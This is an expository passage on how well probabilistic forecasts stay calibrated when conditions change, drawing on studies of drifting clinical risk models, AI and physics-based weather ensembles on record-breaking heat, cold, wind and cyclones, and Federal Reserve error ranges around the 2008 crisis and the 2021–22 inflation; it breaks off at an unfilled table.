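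Accuracy can matter more than small differences in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two models of the same family on a task where the user can refer doubtful images to a person at a fixed cost. One model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower overall cost unless the user referred more than 70% of the images. The comparison used only one way of counting costs, and the calibration difference was small.

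The trade-off also means that the best correction depends on how much change the user expects. In the blurred-picture example, a temperature of 1.6 gives errors of 0 points on clear pictures and 15 on blurred ones, while a temperature of 3 gives errors of 12 and 6 points. If all errors count equally, the higher temperature is better only when roughly three in five pictures or more are blurred. A user who worries more about confident mistakes on blurred pictures than about needless caution on clear ones would choose it at a lower share of blurred pictures. The record on familiar pictures does not show what that share will be, so it cannot determine which temperature is better.

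### Clinical risk models over time

Hospitals often use the same risk model for years while patients, treatments and record-keeping change. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, but overestimated the risk. The overestimates grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for a neural network and a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees). In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found that models of death within 30 days of admission also kept their discrimination but lost calibration.

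In the kidney study, discrimination, measured by AUC, stayed around 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). The same paper describes how EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland.

Two newer studies tested fixed models on later rounds of American surveys. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tested a model of severe tooth loss, and *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) tested a score for suicide attempts among teenagers. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the model predicted more events than occurred.

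| Model | Period | AUC | Observed events divided by predicted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after heart surgery | 2001 to 2011 | Between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline | 0.73, falling to 0.37 |
| Severe tooth loss | 2016 to 2024 | 0.864, falling to 0.850 | 1.01, falling to 0.79 |
| Teenage suicide attempts | 2017 to 2023 | Between 0.852 and 0.860 | 0.83, 0.92, 1.02 and 0.90 in successive surveys |

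Discrimination outlasted calibration in each case, partly because AUC depends only on ranking. If better care cuts every patient's risk by a third, AUC does not change, but every predicted risk becomes 50% too high. A steady AUC therefore rules out only changes that affect some patients more than others.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) distinguishes level drift, in which average risk changes but the risk factors keep their relative weights, from structural drift, in which the weights themselves change. In a registry of Polish intensive-care patients from 2010 to 2020, the association with death differed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 risk factors, after adjustment for the others. Yet a model built on earlier patients showed only level drift because, according to the paper, the changes in individual factors partly offset one another.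 Level drift is easy to repair by re-estimating the baseline risk once outcomes are available.

Knowing that the base rate has changed may not be enough to correct a model's probabilities. Suicide attempts were 0.9 percentage points more common in 2023 than in 2015, but the 2015 score overestimated them because changes in the teenagers' other answers had raised the average predicted risk by 1.9 points. An analyst who assumed label shift and raised every probability to account for the new base rate would have made the overestimate worse.

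Besides the average level of the predictions, analysts check the calibration slope, which should be 1. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, for example close to 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In the first six months, two systems that predicted clinical deterioration and sepsis each lost only 0.01 of AUC, but their slopes fell from about 1 to 0.88 and 0.86. Later their slopes fell to about 0.7, and their AUCs were 0.04 and 0.05 below their original values.

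A third system, which used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days, only partly fit the pattern. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months and then to 0.79, the largest drop among the four systems, while its slope fell only to 0.89. Across the systems, worsening calibration was associated much more with missing or late inputs, such as pending laboratory results, than with changes in patient demographics. Missing inputs are visible immediately, so they can serve as a warning before outcomes are known, but they can't be used to measure how far off the probabilities are.

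Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, on data from years that included the COVID-19 pandemic. AUC did not change significantly for any model. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and the shifts did not reduce the models' estimated usefulness for clinical decisions. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health-software company.

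Discrimination holds up less well when a model moves to a different population. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 on the original patients and 0.64 on new ones. About a third of the loss came from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Another model, which predicts death from COVID-19, was tested in 24 groups of patients. In a new group, its AUC would likely fall between 0.63 and 0.87, and its ratio of observed to predicted deaths between 0.23 and 1.89. A hospital adopting that model could expect it to rank patients better than chance, but could not tell in advance whether its probabilities would be far too high or far too low.

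### What would settle the question

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured the accuracy of many image models on familiar and changed data. The two accuracies were strongly correlated for several natural changes, but less so for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from new hospitals. Calibration needs a similar study, which would compute, for each kind of change, the correlation across models between ECE on familiar data and ECE on changed data. Minderer and colleagues' published measurements would be a start, though these predate the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues studied.

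*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, improves calibration in a small set of similar networks. Those trained this way had an average ECE of 0.088, against 0.272 for ordinary ones. But across a diverse collection of models, adversarial training made calibration worse. A correlation found among a few related architectures could also reverse when more varied models are included.

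The study would also have to separate calibration from accuracy. More accurate models tend to have a lower ECE on changed data, so ECE on familiar data might predict ECE on changed data only because both depend on accuracy. Comparing models of similar accuracy would test this, as would using several bin counts, since Minderer and colleagues found that, for one family of models, the number of bins could determine whether ECE rose or fell with error rate. The study should report results before and after temperature scaling separately, because a correlation in the models' original confidence might disappear once every model has been corrected on the same familiar data.

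Even a perfect correlation would only help a user choose between models, since every model's ECE could triple on changed data without altering their order. The user would also need to know how much ECE rises, which probably depends on the kind of change. Ovadia and colleagues' averaged networks kept a low ECE on corrupted photographs but not on scrambled ad data, and the newer models that coped well with changes to ImageNet lost that advantage on corrupted skin photographs.

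Clinical models need separate tests for changes over time and for moves between hospitals, because ranking held up much better over time than between hospitals. The cardiovascular registry that van Amsterdam used cannot provide either test, because it lacks quantitative calibration data.

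## Weather forecasts in unprecedented conditions

Weather forecasters have one of the best calibration records of any profession. In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a probability of rain, it rained about that often. Forecasters get unusually good practice because they issue probabilities every day and learn the outcomes within hours or days. The physical laws that govern the atmosphere also stay the same, unlike the policies and habits that shape an economy.

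Record-breaking weather is a harder test. The physics has not changed, so a record heatwave looks more like covariate shift than concept shift. But it lies outside the range of local experience, where reliability is not guaranteed even under covariate shift. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

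The problem has become more pressing because forecasting centres are starting to use AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Those equations still apply when temperatures pass a historical record, so a physics-based model that does well at 39 degrees has no particular reason to fail at 41. An AI model trained only on days below 40 degrees might fail there.

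### Ensembles and their corrections

A weather service gets probabilities from a physics-based model by running it many times from slightly different estimates of the current weather. Small differences at the start grow as the runs continue. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of rain. The spread of the runs should match the size of the errors. Analysts check this with the spread-skill ratio, which divides the standard deviation of the runs by the typical error of their average and should be close to 1.

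Raw ensembles often fail this check. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failures to model errors and poorly chosen starting conditions. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Centre's ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.70 at short range and about 0.88 five days ahead for air temperature near the ground in 2022. The ensemble's forecast ranges were too narrow because its runs were too similar.

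Weather services therefore recalibrate their ensembles, a step they call post-processing. One common method replaces the runs with a bell curve:

mean = a + b × (average of the runs)

variance = γ + δ × (variance of the runs)

An analyst fits the four numbers to past forecasts and outcomes, often with an extra term for the season. Suppose the forecasts have been 1 degree too cold, with too narrow a spread, and the fit gives a = 1, b = 1, γ = 1.25 and δ = 1. If today's runs average 30 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the corrected forecast is 31 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5.

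Now suppose the service upgrades its model and removes the cold bias. The new runs average 31 degrees, the old correction still adds 1, and the published forecast is 32. The published forecast is therefore worse with the improved model until someone refits the correction. This is a regime change in the source, with no change in the weather. Vannitsem and colleagues list frequent model changes among the main challenges for post-processing.

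After a weather model is upgraded, forecasters usually run the new version on past dates and refit the statistical correction to the results, which takes a lot of computing. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2019) proposes a shortcut that treats the upgrade as a small disturbance of the old model and calculates how far it should shift each number in the correction. The shortcut worked on two simplified models, but it requires the upgrade to be fairly small.

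### AI models and broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast weather beyond anything in their training data. They used ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds for each location and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then collected the cases in 2020 that broke those records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, counting each grid cell and time separately.

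One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model. All four give a single forecast without probabilities. The AI models generally had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range, with the largest advantage at short range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones that occurred. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

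Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI ensembles to have the same problem, because those models learn from the same historical data.

Critics reply that the comparison was unfair to the AI models because developers train them to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by that measure is 37, even though it will be wrong either way. HRES instead produces one physically possible course of the weather, which may overshoot an extreme or miss it, whereas an average will nearly always look less extreme.

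### The forecaster's dilemma

The other objection is about how the cases are chosen. Suppose an ideal forecaster has the same information on each of 100 days and predicts 38 degrees, the old record, every time. The temperature is 36 degrees on 10 of the days, 37 on 20, 38 on 40, 39 on 20 and 40 on 10. Her forecast equals the average, and nobody with the same information could do better. A rival predicts 40 degrees every day.

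| Days included | Ideal forecaster: average error | Ideal forecaster: mean squared error | Rival: average error | Rival: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 too high | 5.2 |
| The 30 days above the old record | 1.3 too low | 2.0 | 0.7 too high | 0.7 |
| The 10 days at 40 degrees | 2.0 too low | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

On the record-breaking days, the ideal forecaster looks biased and the rival looks better. Her apparent bias grows with the size of the record, even though her forecasts have no cap.

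*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and demonstrated it in a simulation of 10,000 cases. A deliberately bad forecaster, the "extremist", added 2.5 standard deviations to each of an ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict.

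The dilemma matters in practice because the public mostly judges forecasters after disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists later won their appeal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be judged only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of such events, because nobody checks the forecast if no disaster comes.

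Sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. On days when a forecaster predicted 38 degrees, the observed temperatures should average 38 degrees. Fixing a threshold in advance and scoring every day also works, because false alarms then count as well as missed extremes.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran several checks. HRES still did better when they counted false alarms, and when they selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. The dilemma therefore cannot explain all their results, but it does undermine the inference that growing errors reveal a cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, when the forecaster's information is held fixed, the apparent bias of an ideal average never shrinks as the threshold rises. The proof does not show how large the bias should be across a mixture of locations and dates,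 so a real cap could still have contributed to the errors.

### Tail calibration

Ensemble forecasts avoid the first objection because they give a probability for each outcome instead of an average. To test them on record-breaking weather, analysts need a version of calibration for extremes. An ordinary calibration record hardly tests this, because record-breaking days are too rare to affect overall coverage much.

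*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) introduced such a version, which has two conditions. Let t be the threshold for an extreme, Y the outcome and F(t) the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most t. The first condition concerns how often extremes occur:

P(Y > t) = average of (1 − F(t))

The second concerns their size. Outcomes that exceed t should follow the forecast's distribution for such outcomes. For example, half of all new records should be larger than the forecast's median for a record.

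A forecaster can be calibrated overall without meeting either condition. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found this with three kinds of model for British wind speeds, from simple formulas to flexible neural networks, none of which was calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training improved calibration for extreme winds but worsened it on ordinary days. Some corrections for image classifiers had a similar effect, improving calibration on changed data but worsening it on familiar data.

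### AI ensembles on heat records

Two studies from October 2026 tested AI ensembles on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat records. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble with the bell-curve method. They set the thresholds in advance as the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each location, month and hour, and scored every case.

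The table gives results for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last column, which covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The first column of figures shows the number of observed records divided by the number expected from the forecast probabilities. A value above 1 means the ensemble gave records too little probability.

| | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble | Observed records hotter than every run |
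|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble, raw | 1.48 | | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 0.72 | 14% | 9–16% |

These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles would underestimate records. WeatherNext 2 forecast nearly the right number of records, and their sizes closely matched its probabilities. The raw physics ensemble forecast far too few. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than in any of the physics ensemble's 50 runs from just 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

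The physics ensemble's calibration on milder extremes would have been a poor guide to its calibration on record temperatures. Its ratio was 1.14 for temperatures in the hottest tenth of the historical range and 1.48 for records. The mismatch was even clearer in the corrected version. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. In 2022, the corrected forecasts were still well calibrated for temperatures overall, but they predicted about 39% more records than occurred. The researchers suspect that the bell curve gives too much probability to extreme heat. The European Centre's 2021 model upgrade may also have contributed, since the correction was fitted to earlier forecasts.

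The last column of the table illustrates the forecaster's dilemma again. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, but that column includes only records that occurred, so it leaves out the corrected ensemble's many false alarms.

### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics ensemble on a coarser grid to see what happens when records fall by larger margins. They measured the depth of a record, meaning the margin by which it was broken, in standard deviations of that month's highest temperature from year to year. If the standard deviation is 1.5 degrees, a record broken by 3 degrees has a depth of 2. Their main score is based only on the part of each forecast beyond a chosen threshold, but it includes every case, so both missed records and false alarms worsen it.

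In heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble by 18–34% at the old record and by 55–62% at a depth of 2. Ten days ahead, the advantage was smaller but still grew with depth, from 2–10% to 26–46%. In cold forecasts, the AI ensembles were usually better, though for some the advantage shrank with depth.

The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four beat the physics ensemble by 16% to 19% at the old record, while the smallest model, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were each about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics ensemble throughout.

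At a depth of 2, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics ensemble, but their probabilities for heat records were still too unreliable to take at face value. The physics ensemble forecast about eight times as many records as occurred. Two of the AI ensembles forecast more than twice as many as occurred, and the other two forecast only about two-thirds of the number that occurred.

Most of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat also came from days without a record, when it assigned lower probabilities to records that did not happen. Avoiding false alarms is a different skill from foreseeing a disaster. Evidence about the deepest records is limited, because only 28 cases of heat reached a depth of 2 and neighbouring cases may have come from the same heatwave.

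### Which data count as the truth

The two studies seem to disagree about the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many deep ones. The depth of the records and the different grids may explain part of this, but the studies also checked the forecasts against different data.

Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5, which comes from an older, less detailed version of the Centre's model. On the finer grid, the operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both.

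The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison of single forecasts, using a coarser grid and a slightly different set of records. The table gives the typical error, in degrees, of forecasts made two days before the 2020 heat records in ERA5.

| Data used to measure the error | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
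| Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |

Both rows use the same forecasts and days. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and started from it, while HRES started from the operational analysis, and each model beat the other when judged against its own data. Zhang and colleagues measured each model against its own data in their main comparison. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adapted to the operational analysis, and HRES still had smaller errors, so the choice of data may not account for their whole result. On wind records, HRES had the smallest errors whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

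Calibration also depends on the measurements used to check it, so a claim that a forecaster is calibrated is incomplete unless it names them. WeatherNext 2's developers adapted it to the operational analysis, and its ranges were about right when checked against that analysis. Wessel and colleagues checked it against ERA5 and found that its ranges were much too narrow and that it sometimes did worse than the physics ensemble on heat records.

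Thermometer readings are a more independent check. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19% better half a day later, when it was daytime over most land. However, about half of the station records were hotter than every run from the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. This may be partly because the forecasts describe grid cells more than 20 kilometres across, which can smooth out local peaks. The station data support the ranking of the ensembles, but the forecasts would need further correction to give the chance of a record at a particular station.

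### Storms left out of training

Both studies cover a single year, and since then the European Centre has increased the resolution of its ensemble and Google has described a successor to WeatherNext 2. A larger uncertainty is whether the record-breaking conditions were unfamiliar to the AI models. Britain had its first 40°C day in July 2022, but global training data include many such days elsewhere. If the weather patterns behind those days were similar, forecasting the British record may have required little extrapolation.

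Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, varied the training data of an AI weather model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above existed anywhere, which was a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

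The first and third versions forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without any strong cyclones failed. Its storms almost stopped strengthening once they were as strong as the strongest in its training data. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than that, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

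The three versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. A user could not have told from their ordinary records which one would miss a Category 5 storm, just as no record of past cases could be used to distinguish the two models that always forecast 50%. The spread of the failed version's forecasts would not have helped either. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times and ran it from 51 slightly different starting points per storm, and none of the failed version's forecasts realistically reached the lowest pressure observed.

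The forecaster's dilemma cannot explain this failure, even though Sun and colleagues chose the storms for their strength. They tested every version on the same storms, so any bias from the selection would also have affected the versions that succeeded.

Two further experiments suggest that a model needs to train on strong storms with the same dynamics as those it will forecast, but not necessarily from the same region. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still forecast many of that ocean's strongest storms, apparently because it had learned from the other ocean. The failed version's training data also included plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, but these storms draw their energy from a different process and did not help.

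This fits the good results for heat in 2022, if most of those records resembled hot weather elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested that explanation by removing heatwaves from the training data of an AI ensemble. FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and a newer one might extrapolate better. Sun and colleagues expect the problem to affect other AI models, but they say that models may learn some other kinds of extreme from weaker examples more easily than they learn cyclones.

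### Correcting AI ensembles as outcomes arrive

Because weather outcomes arrive quickly, forecasters can also keep correcting their ranges. The adaptive conformal approach widens ranges after misses and narrows them after successes. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied it to three AI-based ensembles: GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. They adjusted the temperature and precipitation forecasts separately for each location, using outcomes from 2022 to 2024.

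A five-day forecast made on Monday can be checked only on Saturday, so the correction always lags. Gibbs and Candès had left such delays as an open problem, and Asch and colleagues proved that long-run coverage still converges to its target when every outcome arrives after the same delay. In practice, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point in about a month. The original ranges had mostly been too narrow, but correcting them barely changed the forecasts' overall accuracy scores.

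Some of what they corrected may have been a mismatch between datasets. They compared GenCast's temperature forecasts with ERA5 and found the ranges too narrow. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, was well calibrated against the operational analysis but much too confident against ERA5. A correction like this calibrates a forecast to whichever dataset the user supplies.

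The correction worked less well on extreme days, which Asch and colleagues defined as those above the 95th percentile for the location and date. Before correction, all three ensembles had worse coverage on those days than overall. Afterwards, coverage improved for extreme temperatures but stayed below target, and it hardly improved for extreme rain and snow. As with Gibbs and Candès's method, the guarantee applies only to the average over all days, so good coverage on ordinary days can offset poor coverage on extreme ones.

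The forecaster's dilemma again explains part of this shortfall. The ideal forecaster who predicted 38 degrees could give an 80% range of 37 to 39, which would cover exactly 80 of the 100 days and miss the 10 hottest. Low coverage on days chosen for their extreme outcomes does not by itself show that a forecast was badly calibrated. The occurrence test that Wessel and colleagues used avoids this problem by comparing the forecast and observed numbers of extremes across all days.

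Forecasters would have little data for fitting a separate correction for extremes. About 18 days a year exceed the 95th percentile at each location, and records are much rarer. Forecasters could combine data from many locations, but one heatwave can break records across several countries on the same day, so thousands of new cases may amount to a single independent test.

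## Economic forecasts through the financial crisis and the 2021–22 inflation

Economic forecasters have even fewer independent tests than weather forecasters. In the past 20 years the United States has had a financial crisis, a pandemic and a surge of inflation, and each affected every US forecaster at once. Economic forecasters also lack the fixed physical laws that make weather forecasting stable. But central banks publish their forecasts, ranges and errors, so it is easy to check how a past record held up.

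### The Federal Reserve's error ranges

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, turns its record directly into a statement about the future. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, describe the method. Several times a year, the participants in the bank's rate-setting committee project growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates for the next few years. The bank then draws a range around the median projection. The distance from the median to either end of the range is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of past forecasts made at the same time of year and equally far ahead:

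RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₀²)/20)

Each e is the forecast error for one of the last 20 complete calendar years. If future errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread as past errors, 68% of outcomes will fall within one RMSE of the projection. The bank rounds this to "about 70 percent". A projection of 2% inflation with an RMSE of 1 percentage point therefore gives a 70% range of 1% to 3%.

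The committee's own record is too short for this, and the inflation measure it projects has changed several times. The bank therefore averages the RMSEs of several forecasters, including its own staff, the Congressional Budget Office and two surveys of private economists. For inflation, it uses errors in forecasting the consumer price index (CPI), although the committee now projects the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the staff's errors were only modestly larger for the CPI than for the PCE index.

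The 20 years are a rolling window, and a longer window would reduce noise but adapt more slowly. When the Federal Reserve introduced the method in 2007, it acknowledged that past errors measure only average past uncertainty, not how far current conditions differ from it. So it also asks each participant whether the outlook is more uncertain than usual, less uncertain or about the same.

### The ranges before and after 2008

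The financial crisis tested the method almost immediately. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008) gives the January 2008 projections, in which most participants put unemployment at 5.0% to 5.3% at the end of 2009, with an error range of ±0.8 points. Unemployment averaged 9.9% in the last quarter of 2009, a miss of almost six times that margin.

Most participants had said that growth and unemployment were more uncertain than usual, and that unemployment was more likely to be above their projections than below them. Both judgments were correct. But the bank had no rule for turning them into a wider range, so they did not help readers who relied on the numbers.

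For forecasts made early in the year, the table compares the early 2008 ranges with those that Reifschneider and Tulip calculated from later errors, including errors from the crisis. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Next year, errors from 1986–2006 | Next year, errors from 1996–2015 | Year after next, errors from 1986–2006 | Year after next, errors from 1996–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
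| GDP growth | ±1.4 | ±2.1 | ±1.4 | ±2.1 |
| Unemployment rate | ±0.8 | ±1.3 | ±1.0 | ±1.7 |
| Consumer prices | ±1.0 | ±1.1 | ±0.9 | ±1.1 |

The ranges for growth and unemployment widened by at least 50%, while the range for inflation hardly changed. A user who had learned from 2008 to distrust the old ranges would have been prepared for another deep recession, but not for a surge in inflation.

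One bad year can raise an RMSE a lot because the formula squares the errors. Suppose a forecaster is off by 1 point in each of 19 years and by 5 points in the twentieth. The RMSE is √((19 × 1 + 25)/20), or about 1.5 points, so a single year has widened the range by half. Twenty years later, the bad year leaves the 20-year window and the range shrinks back to 1 point, even if the economy is no safer. The errors of 2008 and 2009 will have left the window by 2030. Reifschneider and Tulip point out that their estimates implicitly assume one such crisis every 20 years.

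They also warn that the economy's predictability could change again, as it did when forecast errors shrank substantially in the mid-1980s and grew after 2007. They recommend treating the 70% ranges as an illustration that the future is uncertain, and consider it problematic to use them to assign explicit probabilities to particular events.

The evidence that the ranges cover about 70% of outcomes is also weaker than it looks. Reifschneider and Tulip report that between late 2007 and 2015, 72% of the committee's errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation fell within one RMSE. But they calculated those RMSEs from errors in 1996–2015, so the ranges already took the crisis into account, whereas a user in January 2008 had the narrower ranges. A record with a few enormous errors can also pass such a test easily. In the example above, the range of 1.5 points covers 19 of the 20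 years, or 95%. Similarly, 80% to 85% of the errors in unemployment forecasts made more than a year ahead were within one RMSE, although with so few independent years the difference from 68% could be due to chance.

### Why agreement among forecasters is weak evidence

The bank can use other forecasters' errors because those errors are similar. Reifschneider and Tulip found that forecasters' errors typically had correlations between 0.85 and 0.98, and that their RMSEs usually differed by only one or two tenths of a point. Forecasters learn from the same past, so they tend to make the same mistake when the economy responds to a shock in an unfamiliar way. None of them fully anticipated the rise in productivity growth in the late 1990s or the financial crisis.

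The correlation limits what anyone can gain by consulting more forecasters. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, then:

typical error of their average = typical error of one forecaster × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging six forecasts would cut the typical error by 59% if the forecasters were independent, but by only 6% at a correlation of 0.85 and 1% at 0.98. At correlations this high, six forecasters who agree provide hardly more evidence than one.

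In late 2021, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee had a median projection of 2.7% for core inflation in 2022, which leaves out food and energy, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025). The forecast was 2.5% in a survey of the large banks and brokers that trade with the Federal Reserve, and 2.3% in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. The three forecasts were within 0.4 points of one another, but core inflation turned out to be 4.7%.

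Disagreement within the committee was no better a guide to its uncertainty. In December 2020, participants' projections of core inflation for 2022 ranged from 1.6% to 2.2%, and all of them missed the outcome by more than two percentage points.

### The 2021–22 inflation against the published ranges

The December 2020 projections are the clearest test of the error ranges, because the Federal Reserve published both the projections and the ranges before inflation rose. The ranges come from its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2021), and the outcomes are first-release figures from the Chicago Fed.

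| Year | Projected core inflation | Outcome | Miss | Published error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.7 points | ±0.9 points |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8 points | ±1.0 points |

The misses were 3.0 and 2.8 times the published margins. If the errors followed a bell curve with the assumed spread, misses at least that large in either direction would happen about once in 370 and once in 200 forecasts, respectively. The same surge caused both misses, so they are not independent.

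The comparison mixes two measures of inflation. The projections and outcomes are for core PCE inflation, while the ranges come from errors in forecasting the CPI, which includes food and energy. Because food and energy prices are volatile, a range based on errors for core inflation would probably have been narrower, making the misses look even worse. The forecast for total inflation was also far too low. The committee projected total PCE inflation of 1.8% for 2021, the same as for core, but the CPI rose by almost 7% that year. The difference between the two indexes is too small to explain a gap of five points.

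The December 2020 forecast was part of a broader failure. The Chicago Fed calculated that the committee's median projections for the following year's core inflation were off by an average of 0.28 points when made between late 2011 and the end of 2019. Those made between mid-2020 and the end of 2023 were off by an average of 1.39 points, about five times as much. A user in 2019 would have seen an excellent record, but that record came from eight years in which inflation stayed mostly between 1% and 2%.

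These errors have since widened the ranges. The RMSE for mid-year forecasts of the following year's consumer prices was 1.04 points in the 1996–2015 window. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a range of ±1.6 points, based on errors from 2006 to 2025. Even that range would have been too narrow in December 2020, because 1.6 points above 1.8% is only 3.4%.

A smaller test is under way. According to a forecast summary from Chapman University, the committee's projection for total PCE inflation in 2026 was 2.4% in December 2025, 2.7% in March and 3.6% in June, after a conflict in the Middle East raised the price of petrol. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) put inflation over the 12 months to August at about 3.6%. If inflation ends the year at that rate, the December 2025 projection will have been 1.2 points too low.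 That error would fall outside the ±0.9 margin for next-year forecasts in December 2020 but inside the ±1.6 margin. The wider margin is for forecasts made about six months earlier in the cycle, so the comparison is rough, but it does suggest that the wider ranges can cover a moderate shock of a familiar kind.

### Absolute and relative records

The forecasts of the Federal Reserve's committee became much less accurate in absolute terms, but not relative to other professionals' forecasts. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in forecasts of the following year's core inflation.

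| Forecasts made | Rate-setting committee | Survey of large banks and brokers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
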